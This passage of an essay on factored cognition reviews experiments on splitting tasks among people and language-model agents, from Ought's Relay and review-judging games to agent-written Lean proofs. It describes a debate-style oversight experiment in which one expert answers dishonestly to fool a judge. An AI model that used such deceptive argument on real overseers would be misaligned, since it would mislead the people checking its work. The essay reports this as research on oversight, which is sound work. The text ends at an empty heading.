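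### Ten-minute turns on programming puzzles

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a game called Relay for Ought. Programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematics and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player who had seen none of this work took over. The website checks answers automatically, so a chain of players could end as soon as one of them computed the right number.

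One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one of these problems. In its 2018 update, Ought counted 98 users, 281 attempts at 40 problems and about 47 hours of work. The final count was 103 volunteers and 48 hours. Both counts included four solved problems.

The number is low partly because most problems got little time. Forty-eight hours is an average of 72 minutes per problem. A slow solo player might also need that long, and Goldhaber's team had expected the relay to be substantially slower than one person. The turns were also spread unevenly. Fifteen problems got fewer than five turns, so nobody knows whether a longer chain would have solved them.

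Some chains did much better than others. On the problem Prize Strings, players built on each other's work and found the answer in three turns. On another problem, 13 turns produced an answer that was off by about 0.00000001, which counted as unsolved. The longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, also failed, probably because of a single line of code. The program had to track which digits a number contained, and this line marked the first digit as absent. The players made substantial progress on the rest of the problem, but none of them found the bug in their ten minutes.

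One participant later said that he could sometimes understand the problem and the partial solution quickly enough to continue. At other times he opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases he spent all ten minutes reading. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which he could write without understanding the whole problem. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

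This fits Thompson's distinction between sequential and reciprocal interdependence. Work can pass from one player to the next as long as each contribution is sound. When the program gives a wrong answer, somebody has to go back to an earlier step, and in an ordinary team she would ask whoever wrote it. A Relay player could change the earlier code, but its author had left, so she had only the notes to explain it.

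The players found ways to coordinate. They labelled notes so that others could skip them, listed tasks that were ready to start, and wrote tests for parts of the program. In at least one document they proposed using some turns only to organize the notes. Goldhaber's advice afterwards was to decide early what each part should return to whoever asked for it.

### The dispute over what Relay shows

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited Relay as evidence that people are bad at splitting up problems. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless. Players spent their turns catching up and repeating work, until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought anyone who knew real companies would expect this.

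He presented this as a deliberately uncharitable rant, not his considered view. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, replied that such rants state a one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken position, and leave other people to correct it. The participant's story seems too simple to explain all the chains, since it doesn't fit Prize Strings. If one player could solve a problem in ten minutes, the problem was also small enough for her to do without splitting it.

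Ought had already listed reasons why the failures might have little to do with splitting. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time. Most were strangers, so they couldn't be confident that the code they inherited had no bugs. They also had to learn to make a small contribution and leave things tidy for the next person, which tended to take several attempts. The 98 users made 281 attempts, fewer than three each on average, and a small number of players did much of the work, so many people must have stopped before they learned this. Goldhaber said later that the experiment hadn't been particularly informative, because he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the failures.

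Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted much of the outcome before anyone played. For a hard puzzle that might take one person five hours, he expected a slowdown of more than 50 times, or over 1,500 ten-minute turns. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute puzzle, but thought it plausible that the fifth player would work out the answer and ignore what the first four had written. This is close to what Wentworth's participant described. Yet Shah was much more optimistic than Wentworth about trees of AI copies, so the result does little to settle their disagreement.

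Shah added in 2022 that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on harder problems, although he couldn't find a record of having said so at the time. A rough calculation supports him. If a player needs 8 minutes to catch up each turn, an hour of ten-minute turns leaves 12 minutes for new work, while an hour of 30-minute turns leaves 44. Harder problems probably come with longer notes, though, which would use up some of the gain. Relay used ten-minute turns throughout, so its results don't measure the effect of longer ones.

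### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

The Mosaic sessions in late 2018 used an actual question tree. Ought held seven one-hour sessions over two months, with participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace and saw only one workspace at a time.

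Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in the tree, which is six times as long or more. The total labour may have increased even more, because several people were working at once. Each session lasted an hour, so the participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

Ought responded by adding "oracles", participants with unlimited time and all the background information, who directly answer the subquestions the researchers expect to learn least from. This lets the other participants concentrate on the harder splits. But an oracle who has read the entire passage may notice a clash that an isolated worker would miss, so a tree that succeeds with oracles is weaker evidence that isolated workers can coordinate.

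Ought was hesitant to draw conclusions about feasibility, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with a bit more practice and time per question. It also thought that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. Stuhlmüller later explained that Ought had run its experiments up to that point to get feedback on the setup, which changed from week to week. The slowdown is best read as a rough impression from people who were still learning the method.

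The reading questions also limit what the sessions can show about interdependence. What "it" refers to in a sentence may depend on the paragraph's topic, and the topic may be clearer once the reader knows what "it" is. But these are linked facts, like the dates of the historian's two letters, so two isolated workers can both be right. Even a perfect score on the SAT questions would not show whether isolated workers can make linked choices, such as a venue and a date.

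### From doing the task to checking the answer

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in a tree and asked them to judge answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree. Where experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use those answers and split up only the work of checking them. Ought gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to do.

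A Sudoku also shows how this change affects coupled subquestions. Whoever fills in the grid must make each cell fit the others in its row, column and box. Checking a finished grid takes 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, and none of them needs the result of another. The solver has already dealt with the dependencies. Similarly, an expert who proposes a complete plan for a meeting has already matched the venue to the date, and the tree only has to find out whether she did it well. It may still be hard to tell whether a better plan exists, since that takes more than checking the plan for clashes.

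Ought tested this with a game about reviews of music albums. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who could read the whole review each gave an answer, one honestly and one to fool the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started a new game, in which a different judge decided which of the two replies was honest. The experts could argue as they liked but couldn't misquote the review.

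By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. It had hoped players would discover good strategies as they competed, but many of their strategies suited only this game. Trees also remained large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without answering the top question.

To keep trees small, Ought had the experts agree to follow only one path down the tree and concede everything else. This is efficient when the wrong answer has one weak point that the honest expert can lead the judges to. It seems less suitable when the flaw is a conflict between details in different branches, such as a meeting date and a publication date, because a single path may never bring them together.

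### One judge for each step of an argument

Ought then simplified the task by having experts write out the whole argument in advance. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) reports an experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. She supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review then rated individual steps of the argument.

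No judge had to wait for another's verdict. Some judged whether a subclaim followed from its quotes, and others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all its subclaims were true. A parent might similarly ask for the best date, assuming the venue is 1. The researchers combined the ratings with a weakest-link rule, so a claim passed only if every step passed.

They analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. The table shows the results for the claim alone, for the claim with quotes, and for the full argument with subclaims. (The counts for the first two versions cover two more arguments.)

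| | Claim alone | With quotes | With subclaims and quotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The judges could reject nearly all the false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. Ought chose the cut-offs separately for each version after seeing the data, which makes the figures look better than they would in a fresh test. For the full arguments, the chosen rule amounted to rejecting a claim if roughly the most sceptical judge of any step rated that step below 23%. A different cut-off gave an accuracy of 55% for the same arguments. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on how Ought combined the ratings.

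The results also don't show that a deeper tree works better. The difference between the arguments with and without subclaims was small, and some judges of the deeper arguments had more text to read. Ought employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and arguments and picked claims that suited a small tree.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. A reader of the whole review could tell, for instance because one of them had graduated from college, but the evidence was spread over perhaps 5,000 characters. The second expert knew the claim was false but couldn't fit the reasons into a 200-character rebuttal, so the failure came from the length limit rather than from any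 need for mutual adjustment.

Another argument failed because its subclaims, even taken together, did not establish its main claim. The main claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. They did not show that the politics were the reason for the excitement, and in fact the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap even though they could see all the subclaims.

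### Short tasks with the interfaces already fixed

A later programming experiment had a control group, which Relay lacked. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza randomly assigned 28 developers to work either alone or in crowds of seven. All spent four hours on parts of a small online shopping service. Those working alone used ordinary tools and a list of tasks, while those in crowds received microtasks, which are short jobs with a specific goal, such as identifying one thing that a function should do, writing a test for it and adding the code.

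Developers working on microtasks made their first contribution after 44 minutes, compared with 164 minutes for those who worked alone. A crowd of seven completed 5.76 times as much work per hour as a single developer, though each member was less productive than a solo developer by a factor of 1.3. A panel that didn't know who had written which code found no significant difference in quality.

This loss of productivity is far smaller than the slowdown in Mosaic, but the developers didn't have to decide how to divide the program. In Crowd Microservices, a system for work of this kind, a client first defines the service's endpoints (the points where other programs can call it) and the types of data it handles. If two functions exchange an order, for example, the client has to decide what an order contains, based on what both functions require. Two developers can then work on the functions separately.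 In Thompson's terms, standardization has replaced mutual adjustment. Aghayi and LaToza did not study the effort of preparing the work, so their figures leave out the effort of making these decisions.

*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020), which describes several studies of the method, provides some evidence that this effort matters in practice. It reports that developers in a project with the Japanese telecommunications company NTT successfully used microtasks to write and test 8,000 lines of code. The project also showed the value of having dedicated developers manage the microtasks.

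### What kinds of dependence the experiments involved

None of these researchers set out to vary interdependence, but their tasks and formats differed in how much of it people had to handle.

| Experiment | Dependence in the task | What the format did with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relay | Sequential, but reciprocal when an error forced a change to earlier work | Passed everything forward to a new player |
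| Mosaic | Pooled and sequential, with some linked facts | Had a parent collect the answers |
| Album reviews | Sequential, since later questions built on earlier replies | Had experts with the full text propose answers |
| Film reviews | Pooled, apart from how the evidence fitted together | Had judges rate steps separately and combined the ratings by a rule |
| Microtask programming | Functions that had to fit each other | Had a client settle the interfaces first |

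Relay and microtask programming are the closest to a useful comparison, since both gave programmers short turns. Microtasks produced better results, but fixed interfaces may not be the reason. Relay's puzzles needed mathematical insight, which the microtask developers' online shop mostly didn't. The microtask developers also stayed for four hours, so they could learn how the pieces fitted together as they moved from one microtask to the next. Relay players had ten minutes each, and a player who worked out what was wrong with the code had to explain it to a stranger within that time.

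## What do experiments with language models show?

Researchers can give a language model the same questions twice, once with each subquestion in its own context (the text the model can read while it writes) and once with all the subquestions in a shared context. Ought's work with volunteers did not include such a comparison.

If the isolated version does worse, a call may lack a fact from the main question that the parent didn't pass on, or the subquestions may be coupled, so that one call needs to know what another will choose. Adding facts to the question can fix the first problem but not the second. Both problems lower the same score, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing how the parts of each task depend on each other.

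### One context or many

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting a model to reason before it answers a multiple-choice question. The experiments used 1,200 questions from four test sets and a chat model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning in one context. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, also in one context. In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question, then reads all the answers in a final call and chooses an option.

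One question was whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model broke this into subquestions about what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. The second subquestion depends on knowing that Scooby Doo is a Great Dane, so the factored version had to let later subquestions use earlier answers. In each round, the model wrote a list of subquestions that could refer to each other's answers. Isolated calls answered the subquestions that contained no references, and the model filled those answers into the rest before the next round. This is a plain question tree that can handle sequential interdependence.

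| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The last two rows measure faithfulness, or how far the written reasoning determines the answer. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. The factored version was the most faithful on both measures. A fresh context doesn't contain the user's wrong suggestion unless the subquestion repeats it. The final call still includes the suggestion, which may be why even the factored version lost some accuracy.

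Splitting the question lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and moving the subquestions to separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8. Lack of context explains the second drop better than coupled choices, which can hardly be the cause because the questions were about facts, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without seeing the main question. When it got no answer, it sometimes repeated the subquestion instead of rewording it.

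The two decomposition methods also differed in that the one-context version wrote its subquestions one at a time and saw each answer immediately. So 3.8 points is a rough estimate of how much isolation lowers scores, for a model that is now very old, on tasks without coupled choices. Isolation can also raise scores, as it did on the longer computations that Yang and colleagues tested.

Ought also moved on to language models, and its 2023 method is called iterated decomposition. A developer inspects the steps of a decomposed task, finds the one that went wrong, and splits or rewrites it. This improves how the task is split but doesn't test how much isolating the subquestions hurts the results.

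### Splitting up long documents

Newer systems let the model control when to call a copy of itself. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long document as a variable in a programming environment. The root model receives only the document's length and a short opening passage, then writes code that searches the text, splits it and calls a model on any piece. The answers go into other variables, which the root model can pass on without reading. These variables work much like Ought's pointers.

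The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. They also ran a version without sub-calls, in which the root had the same environment but only code and its own reading to work with. Comparing that version with the others shows what the sub-calls contribute.

| Version | Code repositories | Search in 1,000 documents | Labelling a long list | Finding pairs in a list |
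| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Environment, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For the first two tasks, nearly all the gain came from the environment, because GPT-5 alone couldn't fit the longest inputs into its context. Sub-calls mattered most for the two list tasks. In the labelling task, the model has to classify almost every entry and then combine the results. The interdependence is pooled, since the right label for one entry doesn't depend on the label of another.

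Finding pairs can also be split into independent parts, even though the answer involves nearly every pair of entries and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Each label is a fact about a single entry, so isolated calls can label all the entries, and a few lines of code can then compare the labels. A task can therefore require millions of comparisons without any part depending on a choice made in another.

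Sub-calls didn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, one level of sub-calls raised the labelling score from 43.5 to 48.0 but lowered the score on code repositories from 66.0 to 56.0. With three levels, the labelling score fell to 32.0. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the poor results of deeper trees to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder made often and which spread when its sub-calls also wrote programs.

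*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports similar problems in an attempt to reproduce these results with the models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Models made redundant sub-calls, their output lost its required format, and they used enormously more time and tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write). Deep trees can therefore fail on tasks whose parts are quite independent, so a failure on a coupled task isn't necessarily caused by the coupling.

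### "Interdependent" subproblems that have an order

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also used LongCoT-mini, a test of long reasoning whose problems contain what they call interdependent subproblems. They compared GPT-5.2 alone with a recursive version that could make one level of sub-calls, which they ran with and without hints on how to split the problems.

| Area | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
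| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The falls in mathematics and computer science came from the unaided root's lack of a good way to split the problem, rather than from a failure to handle interdependence. With the hints, the recursive version beat GPT-5.2 in every area, even though the hints gave the sub-calls no new way to communicate. It drew a graph of the problem, then went through the graph and solved each part with a sub-call. This only works if the parts can be ordered so that each one's inputs are ready before it starts. So the dependence was mostly sequential in Thompson's terms, at least once somebody had found a good split.

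This supports the earlier point that somebody near the top has to know roughly which questions affect which. In the labelling task, the same researchers also found that the root's first attempt to split the task made a large difference to its final score. The root split the task better when its instructions included a worked example, even an unrelated one.

The big gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 alone had neither the hints nor an environment to run code in, and a short program can search through chess moves or logical cases very well. The comparison also lacks a version with the environment but no sub-calls, so some of the 27-point difference between the first and last columns may not come from splitting.

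### A million steps in a row

The most striking result for tiny isolated calls is on long sequential chains. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) introduced MAKER, a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each step to a separate call. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs one at a time between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call receives the current position and returns one move, and the next call starts from the resulting position.

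Voting can keep errors rare over a million calls. If each move is right 99% of the time, a run with one call per move will contain about 10,000 wrong moves. But a short question takes little compute to ask again, so the system can keep making fresh calls until one answer is four votes ahead. Even if all the wrong votes are for the same answer, a wrong answer then wins only about once in 96 million (99^4) steps. The chance of any wrong move in the whole puzzle is about 1%.

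This calculation assumes that the calls make their mistakes independently. MAKER discards outputs whose structure suggests a mistake, partly because such mistakes are likely to occur in several calls at once.

Voting makes each answer more reliable, but it can't make two answers fit together. If most calls choose venue 1 when given only the venues, and most choose date 2 when given only the dates, adding votes makes the worthless plan of venue 1 on date 2 more likely. The puzzle doesn't have this problem, because each call is given the position that the previous move produced, and there is one right move from there.

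A problem whose variables depend on each other can be split by the possible values of one variable. In an example from *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the task is to find values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula, such as "x4 is true or x3 is true". A worker picks x2 and starts two subworkers, one for each value x2 could have. Each subworker gets a shorter formula with its value of x2 already filled in. Asking one isolated worker about each variable would not work, because the right values can depend on each other.

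One of the shorter formulas requires x4 to be true and also requires that x4 and x5 are not both true. So x5 has to be false, and these two values satisfy every remaining condition. The subworker can find this out without knowing what happens in the other half. One solution is enough, so the parent needs both replies only if the first subworker finds nothing. These replies are conditional answers, and in the worst case their number doubles with every variable.

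### Teams of agents that talk to each other

In all these systems, a parent calls a helper and the helper replies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that models work together efficiently this way, when each treats the others as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Mutual adjustment usually happens between peers, so a channel between nodes may not be enough if the models don't use it well.

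冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum where they could post findings and review each other's. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using about 6.5 million. This comparison overstates the forum's benefit because around half of the 266 flaws were in code that the independent agents weren't told to search. Within the same directories, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

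One would expect that from pooled work, because whether one file contains a flaw doesn't depend on what an agent finds in another. Talking mainly helps agents decide where to look. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so running both methods would have been sensible. Research assistants also do pooled work. Willison describes Anthropic's 2025 Research tool, in which one agent plans the investigation and several work on it together.

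The parts of a game are more interdependent. The person who writes a quest needs to know which places are on the map, and the person who draws the map needs to know which places the quests require. Anthropic asked groups of agents to make a text-based fantasy game under three sets of instructions, which told them to form teams, suggested which teams to form, or made one agent chief executive. All three produced poor games. A single agent might have made a poor game too, so the result doesn't establish that interdependence was the cause, but appointing a manager wasn't enough to produce a good one. According to 冷眸, groups could also avoid conflicts by separating their work completely, but then they didn't build on each other's results.

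Anthropic tested lack of context more directly by giving each agent in a group a different part of the information needed to pick the best of several options. Most groups struggled to combine what they knew. The best group was about 85% accurate, which is less accurate than a single agent with all the information. There was always one correct option, and no agent had to guess what another would choose. The groups lost accuracy because facts didn't reach the agents that needed them, or because those agents didn't believe them.

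In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied choices that depend on each other. They simulated groups of users who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order, and compared using a single agent for everyone with giving each user a separate agent. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four such settings, and the single agent produced better results for the group in all of them.

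If one agent spends more of a shared budget, less is left for the others, so this looks like evidence that coupled choices belong in one node. But merging the agents also meant that a single agent saw every request and had no reason to favour one user over another. Ought assumes well-motivated workers, which rules out divided loyalties in a question tree, so part of the loss might not occur there.

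The remedies help a little to distinguish the causes of failure. In the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again. Some of those agents had a channel but hadn't used it. With the shared budget, designating a leader and stating priorities clearly helped. The information had probably been available there too, but the agents lacked a rule for choosing between plans that suited different people.

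### How a fixed statement uncouples two proofs

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They used 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, far more than any one context can hold, so merging everything into a single node could not have solved the coordination problem.

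Lean makes the problem easier than it sounds. Suppose one agent has to prove lemma A, and another has to use A to prove lemma B. The second agent needs only the statement of A, so it can write its proof before anyone has proved A, and it won't have to change that proof if the first agent later finds a shorter argument. As in the microtask experiment, a fixed interface replaces discussion. A complete proof also can't be circular, so the links between finished theorems are sequential at most.

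The lemmas still depend on each other through the choice of what each one states. Lemma A should state what the proof of B needs, but B can rely only on a version of A that somebody can prove. If an agent can prove A only for prime numbers and B uses it for all numbers, A or B has to change. Anthropic's write-up of the run quotes an agent checking two proposed statements about a curve. The agent confirmed one by working through the algebra. It then concluded that the other was true if a classification already published on the shared platform was correct, and tested two known points on the curve as a check.

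The platform, Prove2Me, was essential because in the initial attempts without it, agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from the Columbia University group that built the platform, adds that they lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Prove2Me kept a graph of all the statements, so an agent could see which ones were ready to be proved. It stored statements separately from proofs and described each statement in ordinary language so that agents could search for results to reuse.

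This before-and-after comparison is about as close as the large projects come to an experiment on coordination, but it has the same ambiguity as the smaller studies. The graph let agents see what others had done, which gave them missing context. It also kept the interfaces between proofs fixed, which reduces coupling. Anthropic introduced both changes together, so the success doesn't show how much each contributed. The reported symptoms sound more like missing context than coupling. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts.

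Fixed tasks alone give weaker protection than fixed statements. In another project, Anthropic had parallel agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. An agent claimed a job by creating a file named after it. If another agent later tried to claim the same job, Git, a tool for combining different versions of code, forced it to choose a different one. The agents had no other way to communicate. They often ran into merge conflicts but could resolve them.

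A claim prevents two agents from doing the same job, but their separate jobs can still produce incompatible code. For example, one agent could write code that reads "if" statements while another writes code that translates them, and each could represent the statements differently. Git would report a conflict if both had edited the same lines, but if the mismatch were between two separate files, somebody would have to run the program to find it.

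### A thousand agents and sixty statements

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then tried to reproduce the Fermat proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher to steer. They gave 1,000 agents a command line, a file editor, a Git repository and a shared database. They told one agent, the lead, to divide up the work, and told the other 999, the helpers, to ask the lead if a task was unclear.

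The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Each agent had its own branch of the repository, and a grader checked every proof submitted to the main branch. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the September team, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

So a hierarchy of agents can complete a huge task whose parts depend on each other, even when nobody guides it during the run. But this is limited evidence about a plain question tree, for two reasons. First, the helpers weren't isolated. Any of them could read the others' notes, which is closer to strong HCH with a shared memory. Second, the hardest choices about interfaces had already been made. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), the definitions in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical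 route, and 47 lemmas that the September team had proved.

The agents still had to invent their own lemmas between milestones, and they must have met some coupling there. But the fixed milestone statements limited how far a revision could spread. A bad choice between milestones 12 and 13 could do little harm to the work on milestone 40, because the statement of milestone 13 stayed the same.

The team's organization may not explain all of the speed, because the November agents ran on a newer model, there were many more of them, and they started with the lemmas and milestones. Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment, and it had no control group of isolated agents. When they put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart for lack of memory, disk space or processing power. The agents' dependence on that machine was pooled, and giving each agent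 its own virtual machine solved the problem.

The grader is as important as the statements. If a helper misunderstands its task, Lean rejects the proof, and the mistake doesn't reach anyone else. An agent can build on an accepted theorem without having to trust or question whoever proved it. Relay players had no such check on the code they inherited.

However, Lean checks only whether a proof establishes its statement, so a true lemma can pass even if nobody needs it, like the organizer's plan worth 6. This matters less in mathematics than in planning a meeting, because any complete proof of the final theorem is enough.

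### When the plan contains a false statement

The start-up Axiom Math formalized an even larger proof, with more human direction. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

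In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe agents that began with a blueprint listing 108 milestones and drawing on 139 papers and books. They list 31 contributors, eight of them credited for the mathematics. Most of the interfaces between parts came from decades of published work, in which mathematicians had already decided what each part should prove and what later parts could assume.

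Some of those interfaces were faulty. Most of the errors the project exposed were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 notable deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that a 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a false claim, to which the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and filled the gap with a new theorem based on an idea Solomon had in 1976.

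Reciprocal interdependence returned here, in a project designed to avoid it. As long as the claim seemed sound, the agents who used it and those who had to prove it could work separately. Once it turned out to be false, what could be proved and what the larger argument needed had to be settled together. People who understood both sides did much of that work. The theorem was still proved another way, so later parts of the classification that relied on its statement could apparently stay as they were. If the theorem had been false, everything that used it would have been in doubt.

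Other teams have built their systems around such changes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that large proof projects fail because statements drift from their intended meaning, dependencies become tangled, and local repairs damage distant parts of the project. Their system, LeanMarathon, keeps the plan in one shared Lean file. Agents first challenge the proposed statements to check that they express what was intended. Other agents then prove them in parallel, starting with the simplest, with automatic checks between rounds. Agents can still repair the plan, but they do so in the shared file.

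*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system built by a team mostly from Tsinghua University. The system runs independent tasks at the same time but makes changes that could affect the whole project one by one. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. This scheduling rule resembles MGM, which stopped the venue and date from swapping forever.

The gain is modest for so large a project. The network behind one of its theorems contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependencies has 458 layers. If every statement took equally long and there were enough agents, working in parallel could make the work up to 66 times as fast. The queue for global changes could explain why the actual gain was smaller, but so could too few agents or a few very hard statements.

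FormaTheoria also had to reconcile two classic texts that defined the same notion differently. The choice of definition affects every statement that uses the notion, so no single proof can settle it. When the system encounters something doubtful, it stops and refers the matter to a person.

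## Do the failures of human organizations carry over to a tree of copies?

Most organizations have nothing like Lean to check whether two people's work fits together. Wentworth, who took Relay as evidence that people are bad at splitting up problems, thinks HCH would fail for the same reasons companies and government offices do. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Defenders of HCH answer that copies of one person would have no departmental politics. Wentworth responds that most bureaucrats are decent people who try to help, and their organizations work badly anyway.

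### Why well-meaning people fail to coordinate

In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth describes a car dealership whose marketing department advertises particular cars. Nobody is hiding anything from the salespeople, but the two groups don't sit together or talk very often, so the salespeople don't know which cars are advertised and are confused when a customer calls about one. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer who needed to reach the marines had to walk to a pay phone and call through a base in the US.

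Wentworth takes the high pay of managers and entrepreneurs as a sign that the ability to solve such problems is scarce. A commenter on the essay points out that the pay may also reflect risk or access to the right contacts, so it is weak evidence of scarcity.

*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, an earlier version of the essay, argues that a dictator could solve only some coordination problems. If two people have to meet in New York and can't communicate, a dictator can tell everyone to meet at the Empire State Building at noon. But that power wouldn't help a biologist find out that econometricians have already solved a problem much like hers. Often nobody involved knows that there is anything to coordinate, and a third party has to look for the connection. Similarly, more authority wouldn't help the root questioner with two subquestions that she doesn't know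 are linked.

A commenter objected that differing goals and lack of trust usually cause the information problems. Wentworth replied that most real coordination problems would go away if the right two or three people spent a day talking in a room. He said they would usually like to, and that the hard part is finding them and bringing them together. Such a conversation is what Thompson calls mutual adjustment, which weak HCH rules out.

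The way a question is split can also cause problems. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* begins with a refrigerator that belonged to Don Norman, a writer on design. It had one control labeled for the freezer and one for the fresh food, but only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control changed both temperatures. A parent who trusted the labels and gave each control to a different helper would create coupled subquestions.

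Someone who understood the refrigerator could split the problem differently. Suppose, to simplify, that the freezer needs 6 units of cold air and the fresh food needs 2. They could ask one helper how much cold air is needed in total (8 units) and another what share should go to the freezer (75%). If both helpers know both needs, they can answer without communicating, and their answers will fit together.

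Wentworth claims that people rarely find such a split for a problem that nobody has split before. He accepts that production lines work, but solving alignment this way would require a good split for every subproblem. If 100 subproblems each had an independent 99% chance of a good split, the chance of all 100 getting one would be 37%. A tree can redo a bad split, but only if somebody notices that it was bad.

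### Finding out whose answer was wrong

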